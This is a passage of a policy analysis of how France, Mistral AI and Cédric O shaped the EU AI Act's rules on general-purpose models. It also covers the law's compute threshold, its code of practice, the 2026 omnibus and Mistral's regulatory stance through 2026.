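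The best evidence on timing comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. That seems right for December 2023, the last stretch of negotiations on the Act. Whether the talks with Microsoft had begun by the non-paper of 18 November, a little over three months before the deal was announced, depends on what Smith meant by "some months". The talks are unlikely to explain the French government's objections of June 2023, more than eight months before the deal.

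Morin-Desailly had made a broader version of the charge before the partnership was public. She said that American interests were heavily represented among Mistral's owners and that O had become the best advocate of the American giants. She added that, as minister, he had defended choosing Microsoft to host France's health data platform. Barrot answered that France was the keenest defender of digital sovereignty in Europe and wanted to free itself from the American companies' hold. Mensch told the 2026 inquiry that venture capital firms held less than 30% of Mistral. He said he would have been delighted to have European venture capital firms as investors, but there were none.

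American companies stood to gain from the non-paper, which would have spared their models binding rules. But Mistral had its own reasons to oppose rules on models, and a company such as Microsoft could let a more sympathetic company make the argument without directing it. To show that Mistral acted as a front, critics would need evidence that Microsoft influenced what Mistral asked for, not just a shared interest and overlapping dates.

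### O's testimony

O testified under oath before the inquiry on 13 May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted as he moved from the government to Mistral. O said his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send quotations to prove it. He said discussion of the Act had begun while he was minister, but the parts he had publicly objected to arrived in September 2023. He reminded her that ChatGPT did not exist before November 2022.

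He complained that the final law regulates models above a certain level of computing power regardless of their use, so a weather service and a maker of children's products could face the same rules. He called the original version of the Act "very balanced" and said he would accept strong obligations for risky uses, or for companies with very many users. He also regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, even though they would apply to his new company, which makes AI products for education. When Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, he could not recall them.

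Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts Cédric O's later lobbying with a remark he made as minister at a technology conference in New York in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He added that he would accept this even if it meant different frameworks in the US and the EU. The group says he was talking about AI. The remark shows a change of tone, but it does not prove that he contradicted himself, because the quoted words do not mention models and someone can want more regulation of AI in hiring or policing while opposing a threshold based on computing power.

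The French draft of May 2022 is better evidence, and it partly supports O. It tied duties to possible high-risk uses, contained no computing threshold and exempted small companies. But it also applied to providers that supplied only a pre-trained model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawmakers should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. A presidency draft is not a statement of a minister's personal views, but O did not mention this one to the inquiry, which leaves his account of when the subject came up incomplete.

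The dates in 2023 are the biggest problem with O's answer. Parliament adopted its rules on foundation models in June, and O's open letter against the Act came out the same month, three months before he says the provisions he objected to arrived. If he meant only the computing threshold, his date is roughly right, since the negotiators took up the idea of separate rules for the most powerful models that autumn. He may also be consistent on that point, as nobody has produced a statement by him in favour of such a threshold. But his answer then leaves out the campaign against Parliament's text, which had no threshold and was the real subject of Chatelain's question.

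### Did lobbying change the French position?

The timing fits a lobbying explanation and a more ordinary one equally well. In April 2023 Barrot told the Senate that generative AI should certainly be regulated. Mistral was founded at the end of that month, and by mid-June Barrot was attacking Parliament's rules for generative AI. But those rules were only then taking shape, so the government had little to object to before. Its worry that regulation would squeeze out European AI companies also predated Mistral by more than a year.

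France's shift between June and November is harder to explain without some outside pressure. In June Barrot was still defending the Council's text of December 2022, including its duties for general-purpose systems. When Parliament then gave ground and accepted the tiered plan, France hardened its position instead of moving towards a deal. Mistral campaigned hardest during these months. Other explanations are possible, such as a growing belief in Paris that France could produce a serious competitor to OpenAI, though that belief rested mainly on Mistral.

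Germany had a similar case. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued for regulating applications rather than models, which became the German government's position. But the economy ministry had its own motives and was already at least partly receptive. An internal memo of April 2023, before any of those meetings, recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media coverage.

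Italy had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha but still signed the non-paper, so a government could evidently reach this position without a national champion lobbying for it. This is only moderate evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because France moved first and Italy may have joined to secure industrial cooperation with its two larger partners. Officials from the three countries had discussed such cooperation with technology companies at a summit in October.

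American companies were also lobbying. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three European commissioners in a single day, and Corporate Europe Observatory calculates that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. In 2022, before Mistral existed, the US government had asked for a broader exemption for general-purpose AI. So there would have been strong pressure against the rules even without Mistral. But Mistral, unlike the American companies, could present itself as a French company that the rules might hurt.

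The French state also stood to gain if Mistral did well, because Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was an early shareholder. This makes influence harder to trace, since a government that already wants a company to succeed needs little persuading. That the government was helping to write rules for a company it partly owned is also a reason for more openness about their contacts.

Mistral and O probably affected the French position, mainly by making it firmer and by giving France a specific company to protect. The case that they caused it is weaker. France already had industrial ambitions, and it would very likely have resisted Parliament's text in some form without Mistral and O, though it might have accepted the tiered plan.

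Lobbying records are unlikely to settle the matter. The French register counts only contacts that the lobbyist initiates, as a deputy pointed out at an earlier Assemblée nationale hearing on the HATVP. If the president invites a founder to dinner, or a minister's aide calls a company to ask what it thinks of a draft, the contact does not have to be listed. Lists of meetings can show who had access and when, but they seldom show what anyone said, and they cannot show what an official would have done without the meetings. The French government's negotiating instructions from June to November 2023 would be much better evidence, especially if historians could compare them with drafts and messages from Mistral.

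## The final law and its application since

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after 37 hours of talks. Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible, called it "historic" in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. The rules on models followed the tiered plan that the French, German and Italian governments had rejected three weeks earlier. According to Bertuzzi (2024), Parliament had been united against exempting the most powerful kind of AI and leaving the whole burden to smaller companies.

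### What providers of models must do

The final law speaks of "general-purpose AI models", roughly what negotiators had called foundation models. Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation and hand it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
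- publish a summary of the content used to train the model

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk". They must still follow the copyright rules, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms. The exemption suited Mistral, which had become known by giving its first models away.

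Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It does not need permission to cross it, although some people in the French debate have spoken as if it did. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and can also place models below the threshold in the upper tier. It does not approve training runs or releases, but it can intervene afterwards and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw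 a model.

For the recruitment firm that builds an applicant-ranking tool, the final law is in one respect better than the French draft of 2022. It has no general exemption for small companies, so even the 22-person start-up must give the firm information unless its model is open source. But a large company whose model is below the threshold does not have to meet the risk management, data governance and accuracy requirements that the 2022 draft would have imposed if the company allowed high-risk uses.

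### What France obtained

| Demand in the non-paper of November 2023 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules for foundation models | Binding duties for all general-purpose AI models | Refused |
| No two-tier approach | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Refused |
| A published model card | Documentation for authorities and customers, but only the training summary has to be public | Partly met |
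| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | A voluntary code of practice that helps companies prove they meet their legal duties | Partly met |
| No sanctions at first | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Partly met |
| A governance body that could help with guidelines and check model cards | An AI Office within the Commission, with powers to investigate | Met, and exceeded |

France failed to keep the law from regulating models as well as uses, but it had more success in limiting what the law demands. *France's Mistral takes victory lap* (2023), a press article written soon after the deal, judged that Mistral and the French government had achieved their goal of limiting the restrictions on powerful models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the outcome, took a similar view. In the title of its 2024 report, it accused European start-ups of helping Big Tech to "gut"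 the Act.

The final law can fairly be said to "gut" Parliament's rules for models below the threshold, since it dropped both the duty to reduce risks and the independent testing. The word is too strong for models above the threshold, where the law kept most of what the Spanish presidency had proposed in early November, though it lets providers do the testing themselves.

### From Macron's criticism to the French vote

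Macron sounded dissatisfied with the outcome. In Toulouse on 11 December, he said of the rules, "I think it's not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He complained that Europe was choosing to regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, and would end up regulating "things that we will no longer produce or invent", in the translation given by Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*. Six months earlier, at VivaTech, he had complained that Europe was regulating too slowly. The two remarks are consistent only if, in June, he wanted a quick agreement on light rules.

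The French government then tried to reopen the deal. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency that month, presented the final text on 24 January 2024 and told member states to accept or reject it as it stood. Bertuzzi reported that France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote while it looked for enough allies to win concessions or reject the agreement. Days before the vote, countries led by France were still seeking changes, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*.

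France lost the support of Germany and Italy. Wissing, the German minister, was isolated in his own coalition and dropped his reservations. Italy was chairing the G7 and preferred to avoid a quarrel. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry opposed the text, but the culture ministry wanted the copyright rules and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for law enforcement. Much of what other governments took to be the French position in these months was therefore the economy ministry's position.

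On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France dropped its objections that the duty to disclose training content was too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low. An EU diplomat told Reuters that French support came with "strict conditions", including protection for business secrets and no administrative overload (Insurance Journal, 2024). These conditions had little effect on the law itself. A source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

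France obtained a declaration by the Commission about how it would apply the law. The French government recalled its contents in May 2024 in a formal statement on the law's adoption, included in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Commission had promised to consult companies to avoid duplicate paperwork, to write a template for the training summary that balanced trade secrets against copyright, and to keep the criteria for classifying models up to date. France now welcomed the Act as an "innovative text" and the first building block of AI regulation worldwide. Governments usually praise laws they have just voted for, so France's specific requests are more informative. They concern the cost of the rules and the level of the threshold, and no longer whether binding rules for models should exist.

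### The code of practice

The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025. On 10 July, the Commission had published the code of practice drafted by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that companies may prove compliance in other ways, but that those that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The copyright chapter requires signatories to collect only lawfully accessible data from the web, respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs, and handle complaints from rightsholders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

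Mistral signed all three chapters of the code and was among the first 26 signatories, along with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's signature suggests that it could tolerate the rules, but not that it liked them, because the legal duties would have applied even if it had not signed.

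Training data may be the hardest part for Mistral. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company no points for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes its help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The Act requires a summary of training data rather than the datasets themselves, so Mistral can keep most details secret and still comply, but it cannot stay silent about new models. French legislators have meanwhile pushed for more. On 8 April 2026 the Senate adopted a bill to create a legal presumption that AI providers have used cultural works, according to Michallet and Garnier (2026) in *L’entreprise 5.0*.

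### Has Mistral crossed the threshold?

Mistral has probably trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, but it calls both estimates low-precision. It worked out the first from the known cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and a small overestimate would put the model below the threshold. The second is further above the threshold, but it rests partly on benchmark scores, and estimates made that way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

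Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February 2024, the day of the Microsoft announcement. If Epoch AI is right, the company France most wanted to protect had a model above the threshold less than three months after the deal on the Act, and before the law was in force. That would help explain why France thought the threshold was too low.

Mistral's newer models are not in Epoch AI's table, but their training compute can be roughly estimated from the company's power use. Arthur Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral needs tens of megawatts to train its models, and that one AI chip draws about 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 20 megawatts would power 10,000 chips. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for recent chips, they would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Mistral would have to keep its training runs shorter than that to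 stay below 10^25.

Mistral is not publicly known to have notified the Commission. This is weak evidence that it has stayed under the threshold, because a company can notify the Commission without announcing it, and the Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

France's complaint about the threshold has gained support over time. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Deciding how far to raise the threshold is harder. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude both Mistral models, but also nearly all the others for which Epoch AI gives a figure,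 leaving only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3.

### The omnibus and the start of enforcement

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but mostly outside the rules on general-purpose AI. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends existing rules in one package. Companies and member states had complained about the pace, and the technical standards for proving compliance with the high-risk rules were not ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

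Your AI Reference noted after the political agreement in May that the core duties on models had stayed the same. The change for model providers was in supervision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, when one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office now clearly supervises the system too, except in some areas, such as policing and finance, that are reserved for national authorities. This should mean fewer regulators for Mistral, which sells applications built on its own models.

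The result is close to the reverse of what France argued for in 2023, when it accepted binding rules for uses but not for models. By December 2026, the duties on models had applied for 16 months, while the main duties on risky uses had not yet taken effect. The recruitment firm can already demand information from its model supplier, but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements that this information is meant to help it meet.

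The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both figures are lower than those in the French draft of 2022. If Mistral reaches the €1 billion in revenue it was aiming for by the end of 2026, its maximum fine will be about €30 million.

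### Mistral's position in 2026

Mensch gave the most concrete account of the burden of regulation on Mistral when he testified under oath on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he said the company had a compliance team of at least five people. They handle the AI Act, data protection and copyright law, and deal with separate authorities in 27 countries. He called this "jouable" (manageable) for a company of Mistral's size, though tiresome. Mistral was by then valued at €12 billion and had 1,000 employees, so a team of five made up 0.5% of its staff.

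The figure covers several laws at once, so it doesn't measure what the rules on models cost. It is still evidence against Cédric O's fear in 2023 that the Act could kill Mistral. That evidence is limited, because the law O opposed might have been stricter than the one that passed, and fines had not yet begun when Mensch spoke. But France had also rejected the tiered plan, and Mistral has grown quickly under very similar rules. Critics who think the rules were gutted would expect the burden to be manageable, but supporters of the tiered plan had also promised that it would be.

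Mensch's main argument was about other companies. He said that only solid firms can bear the costs of regulation, so it favours large ones even when legislators mean to help European start-ups. He added that would-be founders would be scared off and leave for the United States, and that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and so win the fight over how new rules apply. His point about costs has some merit, since a compliance team of five would have been almost a quarter of Mistral's staff when it had 22 employees. However, a start-up with one model and few customers would hardly need five people, and the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of the models that cost most to train. Mensch himself said the main burden was the lack of a single European market, which forces a company to set up a new entity and learn new labour and tax rules in each country.

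His company's proposals for the law are more modest than his rhetoric. In an April 2026 policy playbook, Mistral AI asked the EU to remove overlaps between its digital laws, define the thresholds for systemic risk, and apply new rules only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist. For high-risk systems, the omnibus largely met the last of these requests.

In June 2026 Mensch also accused American rivals of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for rules to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). This criticism makes it less likely that Mistral had opposed rules in 2023 on behalf of American companies, although that suspicion centred on Microsoft, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

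On 15 September 2026, as calls to slow down and regulate AI grew in the United States, Mistral repeated the charge, telling AFP that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position by promoting rules that would favour them over competitors. In the same statement, published in Portuguese in Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026), it acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors once they have access to tools and some freedom to act, and that careless use of AI agents had already had serious consequences. It listed suitable computing infrastructure, oversight and strict separation of access rights as safeguards. All three concern how a company deploys a model rather than how a developer trains it. In 2023, Mistral and the French government had also wanted the law to place responsibility on deployment.
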